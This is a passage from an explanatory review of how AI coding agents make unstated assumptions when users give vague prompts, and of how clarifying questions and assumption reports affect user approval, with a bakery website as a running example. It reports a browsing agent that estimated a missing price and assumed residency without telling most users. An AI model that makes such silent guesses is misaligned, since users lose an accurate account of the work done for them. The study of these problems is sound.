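Raters gave the applications almost equal ratings when they judged each one alone, and found Firebase Studio's slightly harder to use than the rest. In direct comparisons, however, raters preferred Firebase Studio's applications on every measure. A vibe coder who sees only one result, like a rater judging one application alone, may find it clear and usable without realising what another version would have offered.

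The experiment doesn't directly measure whether users notice assumptions. The raters had not written the prompts, so they had no intentions of their own to check against, and nobody asked them which choices they had spotted. Comparisons may also simply be more sensitive to small differences in quality, and the differences here were small. Quome, the company whose cloud service hosted the applications, funded the study.

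In Ortiz and colleagues' comparisons, the platforms ranked in the same order for appeal, ease of use and trust. This gives little support to their conclusion that visual polish and reliability often diverge. Firebase Studio may have made better applications overall, or raters may have trusted applications more because they looked better. If looks did increase trust, an attractive page could make a user less likely to look for hidden choices.

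### Whether experts notice more

Programmers can notice choices that have no obvious effect on the screen. In the videos Sarkar and Drosos studied, one creator recognised that an application was trying to connect to the wrong database and corrected its settings by hand. Another saw that the model was drawing a diagram from basic web elements and suspected that a library for the job already existed. A beginner would probably not have known there was another option. One vibe coder in the study by Chou and colleagues believed the website they were building was a mobile app.

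Experts are also more likely to look at the code. Chou and colleagues watched sessions by five professional programmers and two people without professional training. Four of the professionals read at least some of the code, while neither of the other two did. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, about 45% of professionals said that they always check generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check it had no programming training.

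Fawzy and colleagues then took into account how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without it. The group people belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked, but independent coding did. Each step up the scale of weekly hours spent coding independently raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15%. This suggests that practice matters more than which group someone belongs to, though expertise is still relevant because independent coding is much of what separates professionals from the other groups.

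These figures are self-reported, and people who check more often do not necessarily notice more. One of the professionals Chou and colleagues watched never looked at the code. The quick scanning that Sarkar and Drosos describe would probably have missed the faulty search for the sales target. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, participants who prompted freely overestimated their test scores despite their training in requirements. None of these studies gave experts and beginners the same program and counted the assumptions each group found.

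Experts therefore plausibly notice more of the technical choices, but this is untested, and what they notice depends on what they are experts in. A web developer reading the bakery site's code would quickly see that orders never leave the customer's browser. The same developer could test the order form without realising that the shop is shut on Mondays or that a cake needs two days' notice. The baker would notice both mistakes as soon as the form accepted a Sunday order for a cake on Monday.

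## Whether users approve the assumptions

The bakery's owner might notice the site's cream background and still have it a month later without approving of it, since people keep things for many reasons.

To approve a choice is to endorse it after noticing it and knowing of at least one alternative. A shop owner who tries the green of the shop's sign as the website's background and then goes back to cream has approved the cream. An owner who never thinks about the background has only acquiesced. Another may have seen both colours and have no preference. Another had no opinion about backgrounds until the site appeared, and then came to like this one. Some owners dislike the cream but don't want to spend another evening on the website.

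All of these owners have the same site, but they would respond differently if someone offered to make the background green for free. The owner who had approved the cream would refuse, the indifferent one wouldn't mind, and the one who had put up with it would gladly accept. Nobody can predict what the owner who acquiesced would say, because acquiescence describes how a choice came to stay, not what the owner would want after thinking about it.

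A model's guess is also harder to compare with the user's intention when the user forms preferences only after seeing a result. The user may approve a guess that differs from what they had in mind, or be disappointed by one that matches their original request. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), five of the 12 participants added things to their request, such as items from a menu, after seeing the options. They were using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, for browsing rather than programming.

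### From keeping to approving

The argument "the user kept it, so the user approved it" depends on four premises:

1. The user noticed that the model had made a choice.
2. The user knew of an alternative.
3. The user could afford to change it.
4. The user had a view on the matter.

If all four are true, keeping a choice is good evidence of approval. But any of them can fail.

The first fails for many choices in software, as the last section explained, and it failed in the browsing study too. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened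 to be watching. For a children's museum in the same city, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. The aquarium's website showed the resident price only after the visitor ticked a box, so the agent seems to have made whichever assumption was easier each time.

The second premise can fail even for experienced programmers. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, 14 programmers answered yes/no questions about the design of a feature before the agent wrote any code. Nine said the questions raised points they had not considered. If the agent had decided those points without asking, these nine could hardly have approved its decisions.

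On the third premise, changing a choice takes time and sometimes money. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 39% said they often hit a usage limit before finishing a task. These are self-reports about whole pieces of code, so they don't show how often people keep a particular assumption for lack of time. The premise is most plausible for choices that are easy to see and replace, such as a background colour.

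People who can't change a choice may not bother to form a view on it, in which case the fourth premise also fails. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, had 18 people analyse data with GPT-4 Turbo through three interfaces. Two let users edit the assumptions that the model listed. With the third, which didn't, one participant said they tended to "just go with it as opposed to being critical". This is one person's comment, but it suggests that users' silence about an assumption is even weaker evidence of approval when they can't edit it.

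Other people have a view but not a strong one. A participant in the browsing study asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". The participant knew what a complete list would contain but accepted one missing recipe to avoid further work, and might well have taken the sixth if getting it had taken no effort.

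Users may declare a result finished without having approved the assumptions behind it. In 31 of the 108 attempts in the data-analysis study, participants said they had finished when the result still had faults, even though they had been told that catching mistakes was their job. One task asked for the top-rated products by Nivea, and the model tended to overlook Nivea's sub-brands. A participant who did not realise that there were sub-brands could not have approved leaving them out. The rate of missed faults would not apply to ordinary work, because Kazemitabaar and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the model always got wrong.

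Clicking "approve" is similarly weak evidence that a user weighed the decision. In the survey of coding-agent users, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. Even among those who reviewed code carefully, the figure was 61%. This can be reasonable for routine actions.

### Two guests in the same hotel

Even records of the choices that thousands of users kept may not show what those users wanted, as Gupta (2026) explains in *The Delegation Blind Spot*. Two customers ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, but the same hotel is best for both. Both agents do their job perfectly and leave identical records. Those records wouldn't help the booking platform choose between investing in soundproofing and in transport links.

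A small calculation makes the problem precise. Suppose a proposed change to a product is worth −0.3 to one kind of customer and 0.5 to another, and a share $p$ of customers are of the first kind. The average value of the change is

$$\Delta = -0.3\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.8\,p$$

Now suppose that agents acting for either kind of customer pick one option 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. The company sees the same 80/20 split whatever $p$ is, so the change could be worth anything from −0.3 to 0.5 on average. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. To settle the question, the company needs a kind of record that the two groups would fill in differently.

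The same reasoning applies to defaults. If 80% of the owners who like a cream background keep it, and so do 80% of those who never noticed it, then the retention rate will be 80% whether every owner likes the cream or none of them noticed it.

Gupta also ran an experiment without human participants. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano made 4,800 choices on behalf of invented customers, and Gupta tried to infer from the records which of two product improvements those customers would value more. All 36 comparisons were undecided. Mini picked the best available option more often than Nano (73% versus 56% of the time), but this did not make its customers' wishes easier to infer. The method was very cautious and left the comparisons undecided even for a control that always chose the best option, so part of the failure may come from small samples rather than missing information.

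Recording what customers wanted worked better. When the models also reported each customer's main priority, their reports settled three of nine comparisons for each model, while a simple program that read the priorities straight from the input settled seven. Gupta concludes that a useful record should distinguish what an agent did, what the customer told it, what it inferred, and what the customer later confirmed. For the bakery, the record might list a cream background as what the agent did and the idea that warm colours suit bakeries as what it inferred, with nothing under what the owner said or confirmed.

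### Asking about one assumption at a time

The direct way to measure approval is to list the assumptions in a finished program and ask the user to accept or reject each one. No published study seems to report acceptance rates measured this way for generated software.

Some tools could produce data on how often users approve assumptions. AssumptionMiner lets a developer confirm or revise each assumption on its list, and in Wu's invented example the developer confirms four and replaces the MD5 hash. But Wu evaluated how well the tool finds and revises assumptions, not how often developers agree with them. The Aporia study collected yes/no answers from programmers but doesn't report what share were yes. The questions also came before the code, so a yes settled an open point rather than approving a choice the model had already made.

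The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closer, although it again concerned browsing. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent's answers to eight questions were correct. For half of the questions, the interface listed the task's requirements and the assumptions behind the answer. Three participants disagreed with some of these assumptions and would have changed them if doing the task to their own standards. Three participants, including one of those who disagreed, wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes.

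So displaying assumptions can bring out objections that would otherwise stay hidden. But three people out of 12 is not a rejection rate, because the researchers did not ask for a verdict on each assumption. The participants were also only imagining that the tasks were their own, and people might object more often when they have to live with the result.

The display also seems to have made some people more trusting. One participant judged the results correct because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it, not a meaningful difference. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. This difference in confidence is very uncertain, and the green ticks that the interface put next to completed requirements may have reassured people more than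 the assumptions did. Still, a person can accept an assumption because it sounds sensible, without comparing it with what they want.

In the Aporia study, one programmer admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another, who had to describe the finished access rules from memory after using Claude Code, regretted approving its plan without enough care. A third wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF of any paper, so if this programmer approved a rule, it was not the one the software followed.

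Technical statements are hard to judge even for people who try. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. Explanations in ordinary English did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

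These figures measure correctness, whereas many assumptions are matters of preference with no right answer. They still suggest that an acceptance rate, if someone eventually publishes one, could overstate approval. If 90% of users accepted a statement about how their site stores orders, some of them would probably have misunderstood it.

### Leaving it to the model

A defender of the original argument might give up the four premises and appeal to delegation instead. People who delegate a task usually delegate decisions about its details too. An owner who hires a web designer doesn't expect to approve every margin, and would be annoyed to be asked. The owner has agreed in advance to any reasonable choice the designer makes, including choices the owner will never notice. Someone who sends a model a short prompt has arguably done the same.

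This is right about a great many choices. Many of the Aporia participants said they would rather use an ordinary agent for small edits or when they had clear goals, and one person in the data-analysis study liked letting the model "go and figure it out". Making them consider every default would take away much of what they wanted from the tool.

Delegating a choice gives permission, which is weaker than approval. An owner who tells a designer "you choose the font" can't complain that the designer went beyond the brief, but may still dislike the font. The permission also has limits. Wagner and colleagues pointed out that people who delegate can still regard some choices as unacceptable. In the survey, 51% of respondents said they stepped in when an agent changed more than they had requested.

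Delegation also requires the user to know roughly what they are handing over. Most people have some idea of what a web designer decides, but a first-time vibe coder may not know that "make a website" means letting the model decide who can read the customer list.

It is harder to argue that users have delegated a decision when the stakes are higher. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. All of these developers already used agents, so they were not reluctant to delegate in general.

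In practice, the developers were less cautious. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Someone who lets an agent make a risky decision may therefore be doing so out of habit, without having judged that particular decision safe to hand over.

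Reversibility matters for a similar reason. Delegating the background colour carries little risk, because the owner can see the result and change it. That safeguard is missing when the owner first learns of a choice through a leaked customer list. Of the 175 developers who gave usable answers about what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 19% mentioned limiting or undoing mistakes.

And an owner can only delegate decisions that are the owner's to make. Some of a website's choices mainly affect other people.

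### Customers who never saw the prompt

The bakery's customers did not write the prompt, and most will never know that a model built the site. Their continued use of the site is no better evidence of approval than the owner's silence, because they may use it only because they want the bread.

For some choices, the owner's approval is enough. If the owner likes the slogan, a customer who finds it silly has no real grievance. But the owner is mostly guessing which menu layout will suit customers, so evidence about their preferences should count for more there.

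In *ALIGNUI*, Liu, Sra and Xiao (2026) collected this kind of evidence for image-editing tools. They first had ten members of the public try several controls for adjusting a picture and pick their favorite for each of three purposes. These people had seen the alternatives, could switch between them freely, and could give their reasons, so their picks are much better evidence of approval than a default that nobody changed. Each cell of the table lists the most popular control, the number of people who picked it, and the control GPT-4o chose.

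| Purpose | Lightness | Saturation | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable results | Preset buttons (7); stepper | Preset buttons (8); preset buttons | Colour wheel (7); text field |
| Little effort | Slider (4); text field | Preset buttons (6); stepper | Preset buttons (5); text field |
| Room to explore | Slider (9); slider | Slider (8); slider | Colour wheel (8); colour wheel |

GPT-4o, which is now an old model, matched the participants' most popular choice in four of the nine cells. Two of the five mismatches are not quite fair comparisons, because the participants could not choose a stepper (a number box with buttons to raise or lower the value). The participants also disagreed with each other. For adjusting lightness with little effort, the slider was the most popular choice, but six of the ten picked something else (three picked preset buttons, two a text field and one radio buttons).

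Liu and colleagues then expanded the collection to 720 preferences from 50 people, including the original ten, and gave it to GPT-4o as guidance for six new tasks. They recruited 78 more people to compare the results, although the paper's abstract and conclusion give 72. For all three purposes, these participants preferred the controls GPT-4o chose with the preference data to those it chose without it. They also read the model's reasons for each option, and reasons drawn from real users' comments may have sounded more convincing. Even so, the study shows that a designer can consult end users about a default before imposing it.

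Preferences are the wrong test when an assumption affects something customers are entitled to. A deceptive cancellation page, like those described earlier, is still wrong if the owner approves it. What most customers prefer is not always enough to decide the matter either. Most might prefer a clean menu without a list of allergens, but the few with a nut allergy would still need the list.

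## Asking before building

A clarifying question lets the bakery's owner consider a choice before the model builds the page. When asked whether customers should pay online or reserve a loaf and pay in the shop, the owner learns that there is a choice and knows two of the options. Without the question, the owner first sees a finished delivery form, and the easiest thing to do is keep it. Answering the question is much closer to approval than saying nothing about a finished page would be.

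A model can't ask about everything, though. The bakery table alone has eleven open points, and even a ten-line Python function has several. A system that asks questions therefore needs a way to detect when the user's intent is unclear and to choose which gaps are worth the user's time.

### How a system decides to ask

An early method looks for disagreement between programs. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, described a procedure that runs before the user sees any code:

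1. A model writes some test inputs for the request. Simple rules then produce many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs from the same request, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on these inputs.
3. If all the outputs match, ClarifyGPT treats the request as clear and asks nothing. If they differ, the model compares the programs, works out what in the request allowed the difference, and writes a question about it.
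4. The model adds the question and the user's answer to the request and writes the final program.

When ten people tried it on tasks from a hand-checked part of MBPP, GPT-4's pass@1 (the share of tasks solved by its first program) rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The tasks were benchmark exercises, not software the participants wanted for themselves.

The method fails when a model interprets a vague request the same way every time, which is the semantic collapse described earlier. Mu and colleagues introduce the problem with a request to sort a list that doesn't specify ascending or descending order. The method could miss even this example, because a model that always sorts in ascending order would pass the check and never ask. *CONTRA* (2026) instead starts by generating a broad set of candidate questions. It discards those that the request already answers, checks whether the rest are relevant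 to the program's behaviour, and then picks from what remains until it decides to stop or reaches a fixed number of questions. This could in principle reveal an alternative that the model would never have written unprompted.

Another approach is to train a separate component to detect vague prompts. The assistant in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) has such a component and sends the prompts it flags to a model trained to write clarifying questions. In user studies, people strongly preferred this assistant to ordinary ones.

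The third approach trains the questioner by rewarding useful questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called CLARITI to ask about issues, the bug reports and feature requests that people file for open-source software. Its reward is the average of four scores:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}})$$

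The first score falls when the issue already contains the answer, and the second falls when questions are generic or repeat each other. The third is the share of questions that the user could answer. The fourth is higher when questions ask for the kinds of information that seem to matter most for the repair. To estimate which kinds matter most, the researchers hid different kinds of information from a coding agent in 700 runs and compared its success rates. Error messages and other details of the failure ranked highest, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

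When information was removed from 250 issues, the coding agent solved 22.4% of them without asking questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's questions, and 35.6% with GPT-5's. With the full text, it solved 41.6%. CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues, but its clearer advantage was that it asked fewer questions, 3.0 per issue compared with 5.1.

When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material, though the conclusion may be true. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano, with 33.9% of its questions answerable, still helped the agent solve 29.6% of the issues, so something else about the questions must have changed.

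### Hiding a requirement and simulating the user

Most tests of clarifying questions replace the user with another program, since few people would answer thousands of them. The usual design has five steps:

1. Take a complete task that comes with tests.
2. Delete some of the details or make them vague.
3. Give the shortened task to the model under test and the complete one to a simulated user, usually another language model.
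4. Let the model under test ask questions or write code. The simulated user answers only from the complete task.
5. Run the tests on the finished code.

The designs differ in how the simulated user replies when the model asks something the complete task doesn't answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, the user says it doesn't have the information. In *ClarEval* (2026), a fixed script has the user tell the model to follow standard best practices, a realistic reply that leaves the decision to the model.

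A simulated user has a definite answer to every hidden point and never gets bored. This matches only one of the four reasons Wagner and colleagues gave for leaving something out of a request, the one where the user has an outcome in mind. These benchmarks can't show what happens when a user has no preference or hasn't yet discovered what they prefer.

### What models fail to ask about

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and wrote a question that would recover each missing detail. They instructed six models to ask one question at a time or, if the problem was clear, to return code. If a model's question matched one of theirs, the model got the missing detail. Otherwise it was told that nothing was ambiguous on that point.

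Their main score rewards asking the right questions early. Let $n$ be the number of questions that the model asks, $K$ the number of missing details, and $h_i = 1$ if question $i$ targets a detail not yet covered (0 if not). The score is

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1 / \log_2(i+1)}$$

A model scores 1 if its first question finds the only missing detail, and 0.63 if its second question does. The formula doesn't penalize stopping early, so a model that asks one correct question and then writes code scores 1 even if two other details are missing. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, still averaged only 0.30.

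Most of the models asked too few questions. The tasks were missing about 1.65 details on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Letting Claude reason at length before answering didn't change its score. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per task, many about the wrong things. When two details were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of tasks.

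The models noticed some gaps far more often than others. Three of them always asked about missing numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places, and asked about missing units two thirds of the time. Three other kinds of gap mostly escaped them:

- **Comparison rules**, such as how to break a tie between two items with the same score. The best model asked in 12.5% of cases.
- **Collection semantics**, such as what makes an item in a list count as active. No model asked in more than 16.7% of cases.
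- **Ordering**, such as whether updates happen one by one or all at once. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning never asked.

These round figures suggest that some categories contain only a handful of cases, so the exact percentages mean little. The pattern is still plausible. A missing unit is easy to spot in a sentence, but a missing tie-break rule goes unnoticed unless someone imagines a tie, such as two customers reserving the bakery's last loaf at the same moment.

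Some failures in the benchmark don't come from missing information. In one showcase problem, a stack starts with 100 cards, and the program must process at most 100 instructions, each adding or removing a card. Fang and colleagues deleted the sentence promising that the stack would never be empty. That sentence was redundant, because removing all 100 cards would take all 100 instructions. The model's program still crashed on an empty stack, because the model had started with no cards, contrary to the remaining text. By the definitions used here, that is a plain error, which the model could have avoided without asking a question.

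### Asking about existing code

*Ambig-SWE* took the same approach to 500 real issues from Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each issue and played its author. The six models tested are now old, and the newest are Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. Without an instruction about asking questions, they almost never asked any, even when the shortened issue left out nearly everything useful.

Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped some models but not others. When the prompt allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. When the prompt described asking as critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% and asked needlessly about only 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three wordings. With the strongest wording, Llama 3.1 asked almost every time, whether or not anything was missing.

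When the instructions required them to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues. Its better results came partly from searching the project's code first and asking the simulated user only about what remained unclear. This way, it learned about as much from four questions as Qwen did from six. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the simulated user could also name the files that needed changing, which a real one often couldn't.

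*Ask or Assume?* (2026) used separate agents to look for missing information and to write code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this multi-agent system resolved 69.40% of shortened issues, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that did both jobs. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks. The single agent may have resolved fewer issues because it didn't check for missing information in the middle of a repair, but the multi-agent system may also just put more work into each issue.

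### Users who answer vaguely

Repairing existing software is easier to specify than building something new, because many questions can be answered by reading the code. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the building of new software with 341 tasks covering games, small apps and websites. The opening request averaged 13 tokens, roughly the length of the bakery prompt, while the full document behind it contained 193 separate requirements.

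The researchers also tested three types of simulated user based on records of real developers working with coding agents. The expert gives precise answers and sticks to them, the vague requester answers in broad terms, and the mind changer revises the requirements along the way. Averaged over six models, 45% of questions to the expert clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18% of questions to the vague requester and 21% of those to the mind changer.

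So questions get the least information from the people who most need to be asked. GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped asking after two or three rounds with the expert but went on for 14 or 15 with the vague requester, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with everyone.

After the conversation, each model wrote a requirements document. Chen and colleagues gave the document 1 point for every true requirement it covered, 0 for each omission and −1 for each contradiction, then averaged the points. Questions raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.49. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents (0.73) although its questions had the lowest yield. It may have been better at combining the answers with sensible guesses, but the same model also played the user, which could have given it an advantage.

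An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then built software from three kinds of input. Each row of the table uses a different source of tasks with its own scoring method, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Tasks | Short request | Document written without asking | Document written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

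In the middle column, the model received no new information, but writing out what it was going to build, guesses included, still improved the result. Asking helped further in all three rows. That further improvement may be inflated, because the researchers reconstructed the simulated user's wishes from materials that included the scoring criteria, so its answers in effect told the model what the graders would look for.

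### Nine recent models and paying clients

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent study, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent under test plays the freelancer. It reads an incomplete request and questions a simulated client until it decides to stop. Another model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.

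The experiment then continues with two copies of the agent. One builds the software without further contact, and a task counts as passed only if every acceptance test succeeds. The other answers about five questions per task on what the client wanted. The copies are kept apart because a question such as "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would reveal to the first copy that refunds have conditions.

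GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures, completing 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. Claude Opus 5 completed 63% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60%, and the weakest model, GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 39%. The researchers also ran the two cheapest models without client contact, and again with all the requirements supplied at the start.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna: whole tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna: single requirements | GLM-5.3 Flash: whole tasks | GLM-5.3 Flash: single requirements |
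|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| Request and the agent's questions | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| All requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Without contact, the models met more than a third of the requirements but finished almost none of the tasks, because a task has about five requirements and one wrong guess fails it. A human client would probably be less strict than the automatic tests. The agents had to find out details such as how the tests would start the program and what form its output should take, and a person can adapt to an unexpected file format.

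The newest models still guess, even when told to clarify important details and given no limit on the number of questions. The agents stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed, on average, between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could work out some of the rest from the files supplied with the task, but had to guess the remainder. Because every agent was told to ask, the experiment doesn't show how often these models would ask users questions without that instruction.

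Of the hidden requirements that the client had explained completely, the agents later described 3% to 6% wrongly. Each agent also failed to implement 6% to 8% of all the requirements even though it had described them correctly.

Asking early also worked better than asking throughout. When the two cheapest models could keep questioning the client while writing code, the share of completed tasks fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Stronger models may cope better, but the result is evidence against having an agent start building at once and ask questions as they come up.

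### Questions while the user is typing

A system can also ask questions while the user is still writing the prompt. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh et al., 2026) gives the example of a user describing an online shop, who allows customers to order as guests and then requires every order to appear in the customer's account. If the assistant points out the conflict at once, the user can fix it by changing one sentence. Otherwise, the user may write several more paragraphs that depend on the mistake.

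Their assistant has two parts. A small trained network reads the text token by token and, at each point, waits, tracks a possible problem or triggers a check. A large model reads the text so far only when the network triggers a check, then decides whether to ask the writer a question. The network's timing was still poor. It scored 0.184 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the annotated moments for a check, compared with 0.119 for checking after every second sentence.

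Le and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 programming tasks containing 353 deliberate gaps and contradictions. Three language models stood in for human writers, which is a serious limitation, and the researchers decline to treat the results as evidence about human users. Without help, the simulated writers addressed 16% to 31% of the problems. This rose to 29% to 52% with questions during writing, 63% to 75% with questions about the finished prompt, and 76% to 80% with both. An attempted fix counted even if it was wrong.

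Most of the benefit therefore came from questions about the finished prompt, and questions that interrupted the writing added a modest amount. The simulated writers accepted at least 93.6% of these interruptions. Real people might be less patient when interrupted mid-sentence, which the experiment can't measure.

### Friction, and when it backfires

These experiments treat a question as a way to get information the user already has. Shin and colleagues instead proposed deliberate friction, a pause that could make users consider what they want before the model's version becomes the obvious one. On this view, asking about the colours on the shop's sign is useful even if the owner has never thought about the website's colours, because the question prompts the owner to consider them.

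Two user studies described earlier give this some support. Most programmers in the Aporia study said that its questions raised new points, and Onagh and Nayebi's demanding template works much like a fixed list of questions. But all the participants had some technical background, so it is still unclear whether guided questions help a complete beginner design a page.

Asking first interrupts the user. People often send a ten-word prompt because they don't want to think about the details yet, and someone who faces a dozen questions may start clicking through them, as one Aporia participant admitted doing. The questions then take up time and leave a record that looks like approval, when the user was only going along with them. A question can also come too early, because people discover some preferences only when they see a result that violates them. An owner who can't picture either layout will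 learn more from seeing one than from choosing between two descriptions.

A harder problem is that users can't answer many of the questions. In one issue that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used, a PDF contained unwanted spaces. GPT-5 asked whether the intermediate file contained explicit spaces or "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting program that few people reporting such a bug would know. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. The questions that users could answer were generally about one small thing that they could see, copy or run.

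The same approach could work for the bakery. The owner can't say which row-level security policy the orders table needs, but could immediately answer "Should the orders be visible to only you, you and your weekend staff, or anyone?" The model would still have to turn the answer into a correct rule.

### Ask, state or guess

A model that finds a detail the prompt leaves open can ask about it, choose for the user and mention the choice, or choose and say nothing. The best option depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, develops a formal rule of this kind for agents that call other software, to decide which question to ask and when to stop asking. A simpler calculation with invented numbers can show how the choice works.

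Suppose the model's guess is wrong with probability $p$, and the user notices a wrong guess with probability $d$. Correcting a noticed error takes 2 minutes, an unnoticed one eventually costs $U$ minutes, and reading any note about the choice takes $r$ minutes. The expected cost of guessing is

$$C = r + p\,\big(2d + U(1-d)\big)$$

Let $p$ be 10% and $U$ be 60 minutes. If the model doesn't state its assumption and the user notices half of the errors, the user loses 0.1 × (1 + 30) = 3.1 minutes on average. If the model states its assumption, the user spends 0.2 minutes reading it and notices 90% of the errors, which takes 0.2 + 0.1 × (1.8 + 6) = 0.98 minutes on average. Asking takes 1 minute of the user's time and, in this simple version, always produces the right answer. Stating the assumption and asking therefore take about the same time, and doing neither takes about three times as long.

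The ranking changes with the cost of an unnoticed error:

| Example | Unnoticed error costs | Silent guess | Stated guess | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A font the owner would have changed | 3 minutes | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1 |
| A missing notice period for cakes | 1 hour | 3.1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Orders that never reach the baker | 10 hours | 30.1 | 6.38 | 1 |
| Customer records open to strangers | 100 hours | 300.1 | 60.38 | 1 |

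With these numbers, guessing silently takes the least time on average when an unnoticed error wastes less than 7 minutes, stating the guess takes the least between 7 and 62 minutes, and asking takes the least above that. Asking also becomes a better option when the model's guesses are less reliable. If the model is wrong half the time and an unnoticed error wastes an hour, a silent guess takes 15.5 minutes on average and a stated one takes 4.1.

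The calculation overstates the benefit of asking because it assumes that the user can always answer. Suppose the user can answer only half of the questions, and the model otherwise falls back on a stated guess. In the cake example, asking then takes 1 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 1.49 minutes on average, so stating the assumption at the outset is better. In the example of the lost orders, asking takes 4.19 minutes on average, which is still less than a stated guess takes.

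The calculation is just as favourable to stated guesses, because it assumes that users catch 90% of the wrong assumptions a model points out. Nobody has measured this rate, and 90% may be far too high, since programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study recognised only about half of the incorrect statements they were shown. In the cake example, asking takes less time than stating a guess if users notice fewer than about 89.7% of the errors. If the note doesn't help users notice more errors, stating a guess takes 3.3 minutes, which is longer than guessing without telling them.

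## Showing users the assumptions

Stating an assumption helps only if the statement accurately describes the code, the user reads it, and the user recognises when it describes a choice they don't want. Researchers have tested each of these conditions to some extent, but rarely all in one study.

### What might matter and what the model decided

A model can ask before building the bakery's site whether customers may collect orders on Mondays, or it can report afterwards that the order form accepts any day of the week. Wu calls such questions hypothetical, because they concern what might matter, and such reports diagnostic, because they concern what the model decided.

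A question may waste the owner's time on a point the model would have guessed correctly, or miss the one it would get wrong. A report is based on the code, so it can include choices that nobody would have thought to ask about. But a report can mislead the owner if it is false, for example by listing Mondays as accepted when the form rejects them, whereas a question about Mondays would only have been unnecessary.

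### Reading the choices out of the code

AssumptionMiner, Wu's tool, produces reports. Wu presents it as writing the code and the list of assumptions together, but the version tested in the paper receives a prompt and a finished program and works backwards:

1. A model gets the prompt, the code and an instruction to audit the code for implicit design decisions.
2. In the reasoning phase, it lists every decision in the code that the prompt does not require, and names at least one realistic alternative to each.
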